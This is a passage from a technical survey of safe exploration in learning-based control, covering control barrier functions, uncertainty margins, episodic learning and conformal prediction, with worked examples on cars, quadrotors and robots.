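Suppose the car has α(h) = 0.5h, ε = 1, accelerations up to 7 metres per second squared and closing speeds up to 10 metres per second. With B = 1, a noise variance of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and γ fixed at 10 for each of the two state variables, N is about 1,400 and Δt must be below 0.00003 seconds. All the exploration then takes less than 0.05 seconds. Halving ε makes N four times as large and requires Δt to be eight times shorter, so a machine with little spare control authority needs an extremely fast computer.

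### Results for the car and the quadrotor

Capone and colleagues tested the method on the cruise-control task and on a simulated quadrotor that flies close to the ground, where its rotors work differently. Both simulations used a sampling time of 10⁻⁵ seconds and began with ten data points, used only to set the kernel's parameters. The car often had no permitted input at first, but after about 6 seconds it had enough data to continue without exploring, and it stayed safe for the whole 100 seconds. The quadrotor had enough data after about 2 seconds and then hovered in place for the rest of its 50-second flight.

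The theorem does not strictly cover these runs. According to the 2023 paper, the theoretical number of measurements can be very conservative, and the researchers chose 10⁻⁵ seconds for practical reasons. The proof also deals with a single barrier condition, whereas the quadrotor had to satisfy two, one for altitude and one that combined position, speed and orientation, and it alternated between them when it explored. The simulation allowed thrust accelerations of up to 15,000 metres per second squared, about 1,500 times gravity, so a real quadrotor would have far less ability to correct a bad exploratory input.

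They also ran each system 100 times from random starting states at several sampling rates, comparing their optimistic rule with choosing inputs at random whenever the filter had no solution. Both rules failed in some runs when sampling was slow, but the optimistic rule failed less often. It also needed fewer measurements on average. This supports their choice of input, though random inputs are an easy baseline to beat. For the car, a comparison with an agent that brakes whenever it is uncertain would have been more informative.

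### What the methods take on trust

| Method | Main knowledge needed at the start | Limits on the input | Inputs used for measuring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Castañeda and colleagues | A barrier function for the true system and one usable direction | None | Certified |
| Lederer and colleagues | A, b and a positive lower limit on g | Allowed if wide enough | Certified |
| Capone and colleagues (2025) | A barrier function with spare authority ε, and the top speed of the state | Allowed | Not certified individually |

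The barrier function is the most important item. Engineers can often find a valid one from the structure of the system, even when the dynamics are unknown. For example, they know that a car can increase its gap by braking, but they also need to know how hard it can brake. At the minimum gap, with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, h = z − 1.8v is valid only if the car can slow down by at least 5.6 metres per second squared, and ε = 1 raises this to 6.1. On an icy road where the car manages only 3 metres per second squared, h is not a barrier function at closing speeds above 5.4 metres per second, because no safe input exists at the minimum gap, and more measurements cannot change that.

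Castañeda and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing unlimited inputs. Lederer and colleagues need a barrier function only for the known linear part, with f = 0 and g = 1. The same function is valid for the real system if its g is positive and the input limits are wide enough. Both approaches require the engineer to trust that the inputs are strong enough to keep the system safe in any situation.

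All three methods also assume that the agent can measure x', or at least h', with noise of a fixed size. This assumption is hard to meet when sampling is very fast. If a car measures its speed with an error of 0.001 metres per second and computes its acceleration from two readings 10⁻⁵ seconds apart, the error in the acceleration is about 140 metres per second squared. The car would need a sensor that measures acceleration directly and responds within 10⁻⁵ seconds.

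The computer must also add each measurement to the model before the next one arrives. Adding one point to a Gaussian process with N points takes on the order of N² operations. With 10,000 points that is about 100 million operations, and Capone and colleagues' simulated sampling rate would leave 10⁻⁵ seconds for them. *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (2023), a follow-up to the work of Castañeda and colleagues, reduces the computation by selecting, each time the filter runs, only the data points that matter most for keeping a permitted input available. This made such filters usable on high-dimensional systems and real robots, where earlier work had been limited to simple examples.

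### A permitted input is not a larger region

These methods prevent the filter from running out of inputs but do not necessarily end an exploration deadlock, because an agent can be stuck while it still has many permitted inputs.

The agent on the line starts at −2 and approaches a wall at 1 despite an unknown drift of up to 1.5. It knows the effect of u exactly, so λ is always −1 and the trigger of Castañeda and colleagues never fires. The ratio that Lederer and colleagues monitor never falls either, because it depends only on g. With either trigger, an agent that cannot extrapolate from its data still gets no farther than −0.5.

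The bandit method leaves the agent even further away. With ε = 1, the filter requires u ≤ −1 − x, so the agent comes to rest near x = −1. Staying still or reversing is always permitted there, so step 2 of the algorithm never begins. An agent that started at 0.4 would have no permitted input and would immediately measure the drift, so it would learn more than the safer agent.

Lederer and colleagues note that uncertainty about f makes the filter stricter and increases the control effort. They suggest adding a second trigger to address this, but leave it to future work. In the 2023 simulation by Capone and colleagues, the car stopped exploring as soon as it had a safe input, so it never came close to the boundary of the safe set. In their 2025 paper, Capone and colleagues do not address performance, but they suggest collecting data whenever performance is unsatisfactory, and exploring before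 the filter fails so that more inputs become available.

Even if its filter never fails, an agent that has to reach a reward outside its certified region needs measurements chosen to enlarge that region, as in SafeOpt or the method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues. A trigger can still help by ensuring that the agent has data on its brakes before it enters a new area.

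## Learning in episodes and recomputing the barrier condition

The triggered methods refit the model while the machine is moving, and in the simulations by Capone and colleagues the computer would have only 10⁻⁵ seconds for this. Many other methods postpone the work until a run is over. They proceed in episodes:

1. Fix the model, the margin and the function h.
2. Run the system for a set time with the safety filter on.
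3. Add the new measurements to all earlier ones and refit the model.
4. Recompute the barrier condition with the new model, or look for a new h with a larger safe set.
5. Start the next run.

Keeping the model fixed during each run leaves the refitting for the time between runs, when a computer can finish it. After 50 runs of 300 steps, a Gaussian process has 15,000 data points, and refitting it from scratch takes on the order of 15,000³, or about 3 trillion, operations, which is too many to complete between two control steps.

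Keeping the model fixed during a run also makes the guarantee more stable. If an engineer has checked that every state in a region has at least one input that passes the tightened condition, the result holds only for the model used in the check. Changing the model mid-run could leave the agent in a state where no input passes. Fewer updates also help when the error probabilities of successive models add up, as they do in the work of Lederer and colleagues.

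The drawback is that data from a run cannot help until the next one, which caused much of the delay in the wall example. Waiting can also be dangerous. If the tenth measurement shows that the brakes are weaker than predicted, a filter with a fixed model keeps using the old prediction for the remaining 290 steps.

### Enlarging a barrier certificate

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, recompute h itself. They start with a cautious h, whose safe set is small, and look for a larger set after each measurement. A set qualifies if at each of its states some available input satisfies the tightened condition. The filter then has a permitted input everywhere in the set, and the state never leaves it if the model's bounds are right. The algorithm repeats these steps:

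1. Find the state in the current set where σ is largest.
2. Drive there, with the filter correcting any unsafe input.
3. Measure the dynamics and refit the Gaussian process.
4. Find the largest set that qualifies under the new model.
5. Stop if it is hardly larger than the previous one.

The fourth step takes the most computation. Like the Lyapunov method, it checks a grid of states with an extra margin for the gaps between them. Wang and colleagues check fewer states by using the amount by which each one satisfies the condition. If a state passes with ten times the extra margin that one grid step requires, all states within ten grid steps also pass, so the grid has to be fine only where the condition is nearly violated. They also fix the shape of h and vary a single number in it, because searching over all possible functions would be intractable.

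A barrier function may decrease inside its safe set, whereas a Lyapunov function must decrease everywhere except at the target, so the barrier condition can certify a larger region. In a two-variable example from the paper, the formulas for the best quadratic regions give the barrier region about 65% more area than the Lyapunov region.

The main experiment is a simulation of a quadrotor that flies up and down inside an ellipsoid. The quadrotor weighs 1.4 times as much as its model assumes, and a constant wind pushes it with a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. The barrier function is

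h = 1 − (z + 0.8)²/0.36 − μ(z')² − (terms for horizontal position and speed)

where z is the vertical position and z' the vertical speed. The algorithm tries to make μ as small as possible. At the centre of the ellipsoid, with no horizontal motion, the quadrotor may move vertically at up to 1/√μ.

Learning reduced μ from 6.3 to 0.6. This raises the permitted speed from about 0.40 to 1.29 (presumably in metres per second), and the volume of the certified set grows by the same factor of 3.2. The quadrotor never left the certified set. Wang and colleagues do not report how many measurements this took, so the experiment does not show how fast the set can grow.

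The simulation also violates one of the method's assumptions. The Gaussian process predicts an acceleration error that depends only on the state, but the error caused by the wrong mass depends on the thrust. That error is zero at zero thrust and 0.4 times gravity at hovering thrust, four times the effect of the wind. The safety guarantee therefore does not strictly cover this quadrotor.

The stopping rule could also end learning too early. With a fixed shape, the tightest state in the set determines μ. If the most uncertain state is somewhere else, measuring there can leave μ unchanged. The algorithm then stops, although measuring at the tightest state would have enlarged the set. SafeMDP avoids this by measuring only at expanders. A simpler remedy would be to stop only after several rounds without growth.

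More recent work replaces the whole function h between updates. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026), the agent does not know in advance which states are safe. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and the agent periodically refits one set of neural networks for the dynamics and another network for h. The method can therefore be used in unknown surroundings, but a refit can also shrink the safe set, because a state with positive h under the old network may have negative h under the new one. In Wang's method, by contrast, the new set contains the old one when μ falls.

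### Learning the error without a margin

An agent can avoid the deadlock altogether by leaving out the margin. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, start with a nominal model and write the true derivative of h as

h'(x,u) = nominal prediction + b(x) + a(x)ᵀu

where b is the error in the drift's effect on h and a is the error in the input's effect. Two neural networks learn a and b, and the filter treats the corrected prediction as if it were exact. In each episode the algorithm does the following:

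1. Draw a starting state and run the current controller.
2. Compute h along the trajectory and differentiate it numerically to obtain h'.
3. Add these data to those from all earlier episodes and retrain both networks.
4. Build a new filter from the corrected prediction, and blend its input with that of the original controller, giving the new one a weight between 0 and 1.

The weight rises from episode to episode as the engineer comes to trust the networks more. The blending matters because a new controller takes the system to new states, where the networks may be wrong. Data collected with each new controller then corrects the networks in those states.

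In the wall example, suppose the true drift is 0.5 towards the wall, but the model predicts zero. Without a margin, the filter requires u ≤ 1 − x, so the agent goes straight to the wall and hits it at a speed of 0.5. It has now measured the drift all the way to the wall, so in the next episode the filter requires u ≤ 0.5 − x and the agent stops in time. Learning this took one episode and one collision, whereas a cautious agent without extrapolation would never have reached the wall.

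Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. In simulation, they changed the mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% but left the controller's nominal model unchanged. The filter with the nominal model let h fall below zero twice in the run they show. After ten episodes of learning, h stayed positive.

The physical Segway had to follow a speed profile without tilting too quickly. With the nominal model, it violated this limit. The researchers ran three episodes with this same controller, trained the networks on the data and gave the new filter full weight. The Segway then stayed within the limit in the run they show. These single runs demonstrate an improvement but don't establish a failure rate. The hardware training data also came from a controller already known to violate the limit. Collecting data this way is acceptable if the limit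 is conservative and someone stands beside the machine, but not if the first violation destroys the machine.

How much safety the agent loses depends on the remaining error. If the corrected h' is off by at most e and α(h) = ah, the state stays in the larger set where h ≥ −e/a, just as it does when a filter may break its condition by e. For the car with a = 0.5, an error of 0.1 could leave the gap 0.2 metres shorter than required. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory that turns a bound on the learning error into a bound on the loss of safety. *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) applies this theory to a robot walking on stepping stones, in simulation and on hardware. But training a neural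 network does not give a value for e, and in the first episode e is the error of the nominal model.

### Margins from past errors

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, keep a margin but calculate it from the errors the model has made so far. They also replace the Gaussian process with an approximation that needs less computation. A fixed list of P sine and cosine functions, called Fourier features, approximates the kernel, and the agent learns one weight per feature for each state variable. Refitting requires solving a system with P unknowns, however many measurements there are. With P = 200, as in one of their experiments, this takes on the order of 8 million operations instead of 3 trillion. Zhou and colleagues choose the frequencies of these functions by numerical integration, which approximates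 the kernel more accurately than the random choice used in earlier work.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any model. At each step the agent predicts how much h at the next step will exceed the value that the barrier condition requires, and then observes the true amount. It stores the absolute difference as a score. To cover a share 1 − α of the errors, it sorts the K scores and takes the one at position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. The filter then requires

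predicted surplus − this score ≥ 0

The scores include the effect of random disturbances, so the noise floor enters the margin automatically.

This rule is valid if past and future errors are interchangeable, which they are not when a robot keeps moving into new states. The adaptive version therefore changes α at every step. With a target of 5% and a learning rate of 0.1, each error above the margin lowers the current α by 0.095, which widens the margin, and each error below it raises α by 0.005. These changes balance when errors exceed the margin at one step in 20. The margin therefore keeps adapting during an episode, even though the model stays fixed.

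The paper's safety theorem treats this as a probability of 1 − α at every step, but the update only controls the share of failures in the long run. They could all occur in new territory, which is where the agent most needs protection. (A failure need not be an accident, because h can fall faster than permitted and still be positive.)

Unlike βσ, the conformal margin has the same size at every state and input, so it doesn't grow with distance from the data. In the wall example, suppose the drift is zero up to x = 0.5 and 1.5 towards the wall beyond that. An agent with the original margin stops at −0.5. An agent with a conformal margin has observed only zero model errors up to x = 0.5, so its margin is zero and it drives past that point, where even full reverse can't stop it. The method escapes the deadlock by assuming that the model will be about as accurate in new places as in old ones.

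Zhou and colleagues tested a simulated point robot that has to avoid a round obstacle, and a pendulum whose model has the wrong mass and length. For each model type, they ran ten learning processes of 50 episodes and recorded the smallest h in each.

| Model | Smallest h, point robot | Smallest h, pendulum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.34 ± 0.1 |
| Random Fourier features | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.017 ± 0.007 |
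| Fourier features by numerical integration | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.009 ± 0.005 |

They report that h stayed positive with all three models, whereas a filter without the margin let the robot hit the obstacle. The clearance was small, though. For the point robot, an h of 0.009 means a distance of 0.0075 from an obstacle of radius 0.6, and the random disturbance in a single step has a standard deviation of 0.01. The pendulum with the Gaussian process stayed much further from its limits. Its reward converged fastest but ended lower than with the other two models.

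A successor, SafeCARL, uses features that are linear in the input, so the model can learn errors in the effect of the input as well as in the drift. This would have helped with Wang's overweight quadrotor. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeCARL kept h positive throughout training in all 100 cart-pole experiments and in 98 of 100 quadrotor experiments. Without the margin, it did so in 19 cart-pole experiments and no quadrotor experiments. The linear form also cut the time to solve the filter on the cart-pole from about 2.5 to 0.4 milliseconds.

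This is strong evidence that the uncertainty margin improves safety in these simulations, but the comparison does not show whether the margin slows learning. The agent learned the cart-pole task in about ten episodes, but that figure comes from a version without the margin.

### Exploring with a sampled model

Both conformal methods explore with LC³, an algorithm that Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues introduced in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (2020) for learning without safety constraints. Luo, Sun and Kapoor had already combined it with a barrier condition in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022). LC³ explores by Thompson sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model at random from those that fit the data and plans as if it were true. Where the data are scarce, the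 sampled models differ widely, so sooner or later one of them predicts a better route through that region, and the agent collects data there by trying it.

In one test by Luo and colleagues, a wheeled robot has to reach a goal in an unknown wind, with a strong tailwind in one part of the area. A planner that knew the wind scored −117.6. After ten episodes, the agent with sampled models scored −118.6, while an agent that always used its best estimate scored −152.0, hardly better than the −159.5 of a planner that ignored the wind. The best-estimate agent had settled on a detour and never found the tailwind. The test had no obstacles, so this agent failed only because it had no reason to explore, not because of the filter.

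Following the analysis of LC³, Luo and colleagues prove that over T episodes the regret grows at most in proportion to

√(H³ · r(r + n + H) · T)

apart from logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, r the number of features and n the number of state variables. Zhou, Zhang and Luo adopt the same bound. For their point robot, with H = 300, r = 200 and n = 2, it is about 1.6 million times √T if the constant is 1. The average regret per step would then fall below 1 only after some 30 million episodes, compared with the 50 in the experiment.

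The bound also depends on a demanding assumption. Luo and colleagues state that safe learning is impossible if the first guess at the dynamics can be arbitrarily bad, so they assume that data collected beforehand determine the dynamics to within about ε at every state and input. Their filter has a margin for noise but none for model error, and it guarantees only that h stays above a negative limit proportional to ε. They show how to obtain such data by sampling from the whole space of states and inputs. The number of measurements can grow like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε may take 16 times as many. An agent with these data has no deadlock to escape, because someone has already sampled the whole space, possibly including states the agent must not enter.

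The conformal version also requires safe initial data, and its additional margin leaves a gap in the proof of its √T regret bound. The proof takes the bound from the earlier analysis without showing that the margin does not permanently exclude the best safe policy. If the margin did exclude it, the agent would be in a deadlock and lose a similar amount of reward in every episode, so its regret would grow in proportion to T rather than √T.

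### A model trained in advance

In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn the dynamics entirely before the first episode. They train an ensemble of neural networks on a million recorded transitions, then freeze it. During the episodes, only the policy and a network that imitates the filter's past corrections continue to learn. They chose this order because earlier researchers had found that learning a control-affine model during policy training could be unstable.

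Each network predicts the change in the state and the size of the noise. The filter's margin is a multiple of the average noise prediction across the ensemble, so it leaves out disagreement between the networks. Suppose one network predicts a speed of 1 and another predicts 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average prediction is 2, and a margin of two standard deviations is 0.2. Including the disagreement would raise the standard deviation to about 1 and the margin to about 2. Where the offline data are sparse, the networks may disagree strongly while each predicts little noise, so the margin can be far too small.

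If the networks instead predict a lot of noise in such a place, the margin is large and stays large however often the agent visits, because the new transitions train the policy and not the model. The noise prediction also depends only on the state, so the margin is the same for accelerating and braking, even at a state where the recorded robot only ever accelerated. Narava and colleagues assume that the data cover the states sufficiently and do not test what happens otherwise.

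The paper's formula subtracts the margin from the predicted state instead of from h. For a speed limit with h = v_max − v, this lowers the predicted speed and makes the condition easier to satisfy. An engineer would have to subtract the margin from h to get the intended caution. The filter may also violate the condition, at a penalty, when no input satisfies it.

In tests on three simulated running and hopping robots with a speed limit, CAPSULE violated the limit less often than three constrained algorithms and earned comparable returns. One of those algorithms earned more on two of the robots, but exceeded the limit more often. The results are averages over five seeds from evaluation runs between training updates, so they do not directly count violations during exploration. Every algorithm received a million training steps, but CAPSULE also had a million offline transitions.

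### Episodes and resets

| Method | What changes between runs | Experience in the experiments | Where a run starts | Needed beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Model and h | Not reported | Where the last one ended | A small certified set |
| Taylor and colleagues (2019) | Error in h' | 10 episodes in simulation, 3 on the Segway | A state drawn from a chosen set | An h valid for the true system |
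| Luo and colleagues | Model | 10 and 50 episodes | The same state every time | Data accurate everywhere to within ε |
| Zhou, Zhang and Luo | Model (the margin adapts at each step) | 50 episodes | The same state every time | Safe initial data |
| SafeCARL | Model (the margin adapts at each step) | About 10 episodes to learn the task, without the margin | The same state every time | A nominal model |
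| CAPSULE | Policy only | 1 million steps | A simulator reset | 1 million transitions |

These counts do not rank the methods, since the tasks differ and some agents begin with far more information than others.

Resets make the problem easier, which the counts don't reflect. An agent that is reset to its starting state after every run doesn't need returnability, but as with MASE's emergency stop, this works only where something can bring the machine back. Wang and colleagues don't use resets, but they assume that some controller can drive the system from any state in the set to the next one they want to measure. SageDynX also learns without resets and plans each return itself.

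## Shrinking the margin without visiting new states

The margin at a state depends on which states the agent has visited, how far the model generalizes from each measurement, and the confidence factor β. An engineer can therefore shrink it without sending the agent to new states, by building more knowledge into the model or using a tighter bound. If that knowledge is wrong, the agent escapes the deadlock but takes risks that the margin doesn't account for.

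### Structure that links distant states

If x' can be any function of state and input, the agent has to learn the response to each input separately, and measurements at u = 0 and u = 1 might reveal almost nothing about u = 3. If the dynamics have the control-affine form f(x) + g(x)u with a single input, exact measurements at u = 0 and u = 1 determine the response to every other input at that state. If each measurement may be off by up to 0.01, the prediction for u = 3 may be off by up to 0.05, because it is three times the measurement at u = 1 minus twice the measurement at u = 0.

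Dhiman and colleagues build the control-affine form into their Gaussian process, which they say makes learning more efficient. They also simplify the kernel by constructing the covariance matrix for the entries of f and g from two smaller matrices, one for the state variables and one for the inputs. With four state variables and two inputs, f and g have 12 entries between them, and this construction reduces the number of free parameters from 78 to 16.

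Learning only the error in h', as Castañeda and colleagues do, saves more. The agent then has 3 unknown functions instead of 12, and it no longer adds up the worst-case errors of the components of x'. If four components may each be off by 0.1 and all have weight 1 in h', the worst-case error in h' is 0.4, even if the actual errors partly cancel. A model fitted to h' learns the combined error directly.

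These two devices link inputs and components but not distant states. Linking distant states requires an assumption about the shape of the dynamics. In *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers*, Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu (2021) assume only Lipschitz bounds. They narrow the margin by intersecting the intervals from all measurements, but it still grows with distance from the data.

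In the wall example, suppose the agent measures the drift at x = −2 and finds zero, to within 0.01. Compare a local model with L = 4 to a linear model d(x) = θx with one unknown number θ. The largest possible error at the wall, x = 1, is

local model: 0.01 + 4 · 3 = 12.01

linear model: (0.01/2) · 1 = 0.005

The local bound is weaker than the prior limit of 1.5, so the agent has learned nothing about the wall. With the linear model, this one measurement lets the agent go to within about 0.005 of the wall. What matters now is how strongly the parameter acts at the measured state, not how far away that state is. The same measurement at x = −0.1 would leave a margin of 0.1 at the wall. A model with several parameters, like the linear systems of Ahmadi and colleagues, needs several different measurements.

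The linear model may also be wrong. Verginis and colleagues object that such forms are too restrictive when the dynamics change abruptly, for instance after a component fails. If the true drift can differ from θx by up to 0.1, the measurement at −2 determines θ only to within 0.055, and the margin at the wall is 0.155. Averaging many measurements at −2 removes the sensor error but still leaves a margin of 0.15. The agent also has to assume the limit of 0.1 without being able to check it near the wall, because all its data come from the left.

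One compromise is to combine a physical model with a Gaussian process that models the remaining error. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the norm bound B only to the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model. A better prior model allows a smaller B, which in turn reduces β.

### Experience computed from a model

An agent also has to learn which actions are worthwhile, and it can do some of this without moving. Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, study a system with known g and a drift of the form Y(x)θ plus a bounded misfit, where the functions Y are known and the coefficients θ are not. The agent has to bring the state to the origin at the lowest total cost. Let V(x) be that cost from state x, and let r be the cost per unit of time, which is quadratic in the state and the input.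 Under the best policy, V falls at exactly the rate at which the agent incurs cost. The Bellman error measures how far the estimates V̂ and k̂ of the cost and the policy are from this balance at a state y:

δ(y) = ∇V̂(y) · (f̂(y) + g(y)k̂(y)) + r(y, k̂(y))

Here f̂ is the estimated drift. The agent does not have to be at y to calculate δ(y), so it can do the following continuously:

1. Apply the learned policy plus a safeguarding input that pushes the state away from the edge of the safe set.
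2. Update θ from the observed motion.
3. Compute the Bellman error at the current state and at other states nearby.
4. Adjust V̂ and k̂ to reduce these errors.

At the nearby states, the agent evaluates its policy without the safeguard, since the system doesn't actually visit them. On the real trajectory, the safeguard changes the inputs, so the Bellman error there is a poor measure of the learned policy.

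The safeguard has no uncertainty margin because it does not use f. It applies the input −c · gᵀ∇B, where B goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set. In the wall example, B = (x/(1 − x))². If the agent drives at full speed and the drift is 1.5, the safeguard stops it at about x = 0.63 with c = 0.1 and at about 0.91 with c = 0.001. At either point the total input is −1.5, but the motor can only deliver −1. Cohen and Belta assume unlimited inputs and warn that a very small c may require more input than real actuators can provide.

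V̂ and k̂ converge only if the data are varied enough. This can be achieved if the real trajectory varies enough over time, if the computed states do, or if the agent uses enough different computed states at every moment. An engineer can try to arrange either of the last two without disturbing the real system, although the number of states needed at every moment grows quickly with the dimension. The theorem also requires inequalities that nobody can check in advance, because they involve unknown quantities such as the approximation error of V̂. If they hold, the state and the estimation errors end up near zero, though not necessarily at it, but safety does not depend on any of these conditions.

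In the main simulation, the system had two state variables and three unknown drift coefficients, and the agent computed the Bellman error at one extra state per time step. The agent reached the origin without leaving the safe set when it had the safeguard, but left the set several times on the way when it did not. A third agent, with a barrier penalty in its cost instead of the safeguard, violated the constraint before converging to a safe policy. The functions Y matched the true drift exactly, so the simulation did not test the effect of a misfit.

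In a second simulation, a point robot had to get around a circular obstacle. A standard optimal controller with the safeguard got stuck behind it. The learned policy got stuck too, but its weights kept changing and it eventually found a way around. The robot's dynamics were known exactly, so neither controller got stuck for lack of data, although the behavior resembles an exploration deadlock.

Computed experience cannot remove uncertainty about the dynamics. Suppose x' = θx + u, the cost rate is x² + u², and the agent's estimate of θ is zero. The best policy for this model is u = −x, and its Bellman error is zero at every state. If θ is really 1, then x' = x − x = 0, and the state never gets closer to the origin. Computing the error at more states would not reveal the mistake, but one good measurement of x' away from the origin would. Cohen and Belta's method therefore spares the agent visits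 it would make only to learn V, but it does not reduce σ.

### Why a valid confidence factor is large

The norm bound B is a term in the formula for β, so β is never smaller than B. In the SafeOpt experiments of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the true norm was 10, so a valid β was at least 10, five times the value of 2 that many engineers use. This helps explain why almost a third of the runs with the correct bound did not get started.

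The other term is easier to reduce. In the formula of Chowdhury and Gopalan it contains the maximum information gain γ. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* takes a better version from a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, which uses the information I in the data the agent has actually collected:

β = B + (R/s)√(2(I + ln(1/δ)))

With B = 1, R = s = 1, δ = 0.05 and I = 3, this gives 4.5, while the formula with γ = 10 gives 6.3. The difference matters for an agent in a deadlock because repeatedly measuring the same few states adds little to I. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) also describes bounds computed from the observed data as typically less conservative.

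Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, find another source of excess caution. The usual margin βσ multiplies B by all of σ, including the part due to measurement noise. They multiply B only by the part due to limited exploration and add a separate term for noise. After n measurements at one point, with prior variance 1, the exploration part is s²/(n + s²) and the noise term is proportional to s√n/(n + s²), so the exploration part falls roughly like 1/n and the noise term like 1/√n.

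With B = 10, s = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and one measurement at a point, the usual margin there is about 1.3, and the new one is about 0.8 if the factor on the noise term is 7. Far from all data, however, the exploration part is 1 and the margin is still at least 10. The tighter bound therefore helps less in the states the agent needs to enter than in those it has already measured.

Like Dhiman and colleagues, *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) relies on a prior instead of B. It chooses β large enough to cover the largest error anywhere with probability 1 − Δ, given the data. As Δ shrinks, β grows only like √(2 ln(1/Δ)), which is 2.4 for Δ = 0.05. The data and the kernel determine the rest of β.

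### What a smaller margin can cost

Most engineers use none of these formulas. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests that the older bound is large and the improved one can be hard to evaluate. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, heuristic values may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That may be enough if a crash loses only one trial, but not if every violation is unacceptable.

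*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* also tests β = 2 without any optimisation algorithm. The researchers generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements for each function. On average, a function left the band μ ± 2σ at some point in 27% of its data sets. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the band probably worked well for some functions and almost always failed for others. According to the paper's description, the measurements lay between 0 and 1, but the check covered the whole range from −2 to 2. The test therefore largely measured extrapolation, which an agent also needs at the edge of its certified region.

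A wrong norm bound has a similar effect. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* extends the certified set with the rule

l(a) − B · √(2 − 2k(a,b)) ≥ 0

for a kernel with k(a,a) = 1. Suppose that the agent knows the safety value at a to be 1 and that the kernel is the squared exponential. Norm bounds of 1, 5 and 25 then certify settings up to 1.18, 0.20 and 0.04 length scales away. A function with norm 5 can fall from 1 to 0 within about 0.20 length scales, so a guess of 1 certifies almost six times the justified distance. The paper tried these two wrong guesses on a function with norm 5 (and a different kernel). With a bound of 1, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, and with 25 it was too cautious to find the optimum in time.

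Assuming too long a length scale can also make the margin too small. In the earlier example, a measurement two length scales away reduced σ only to 0.99. If the engineer assumes a length scale four times as long, the same measurement counts as half a length scale away and σ falls to 0.48, which halves the margin without any new data. When *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* made this mistake deliberately, 12.57% of all runs had a safety violation. The paper also gives a figure of 943 out of 10,000, or 9.43%, for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, because the worst function's violation rate cannot be lower than the average. Either figure is far above the 1% that the guarantee allows.

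*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* tries to estimate B from the data rather than guess it. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, discards up to about 80 with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. In a test on 200 functions, it underestimated the norm twice. It stayed safe and found the optimum on the function with norm 5, and it improved the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

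The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small areas around the data, because functions are often roughest where they are unsafe. For example, a system slowly settles if each state is 0.9999 times the previous one, but diverges if the factor is 1.0001. A global norm has to cover this abrupt change even if the agent never goes near it.

With the paper's settings, the norm bound holds with probability 90% and the confidence interval with probability 99%, so safety is guaranteed with a probability of only about 89%. The guarantee also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which the paper acknowledges is a kind of prior.

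*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* does not use a norm. It samples functions that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as bounds. For one unknown function on 100 settings, a 90% guarantee with 99% confidence requires about 2,300 sampled functions. The method can handle functions with jumps if the engineer includes jumps in the sampling model. Where it has no data, the agent still relies on the engineer's assumptions, as it does with a conformal margin.

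### What remains after all of this

Even with a perfect model, the margin can't shrink below the level needed to cover noise. For example, the car with h = z − 1.8v has brakes that can slow it by 7 metres per second squared. At the minimum gap (h = 0), it can stay safe at closing speeds of up to 12.6 metres per second. If gusts can reduce the braking by up to 0.5 metres per second squared, that limit falls to 11.7 metres per second, and the minimum-gap states with closing speeds between the two limits permanently drop out of the certified region.

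If such gusts occur, the car is not in a deadlock, because no controller could guarantee safety in those states. If they don't, the engineer has set the limit too high and the car avoids states it could use safely. Data are of limited help here, since a thousand hours without a strong gust do not prove that one is impossible.

Measurement noise is less of a problem, because independent errors average out, although averaging does not remove a sensor's constant offset. Some algorithms also turn ordinary noise into a permanent limit. LoSBO certifies settings from single measurements and subtracts a noise bound E each time. In the experiments, the noise was at most 0.01, but the researchers set E to 0.02 because a safe setting could otherwise produce a reading below the threshold and trigger a needless emergency stop. Even if noise raises a reading by the full 0.01, subtracting E leaves it 0.01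 below the true value, so a setting with q below 0.01 can never certify a neighbour.

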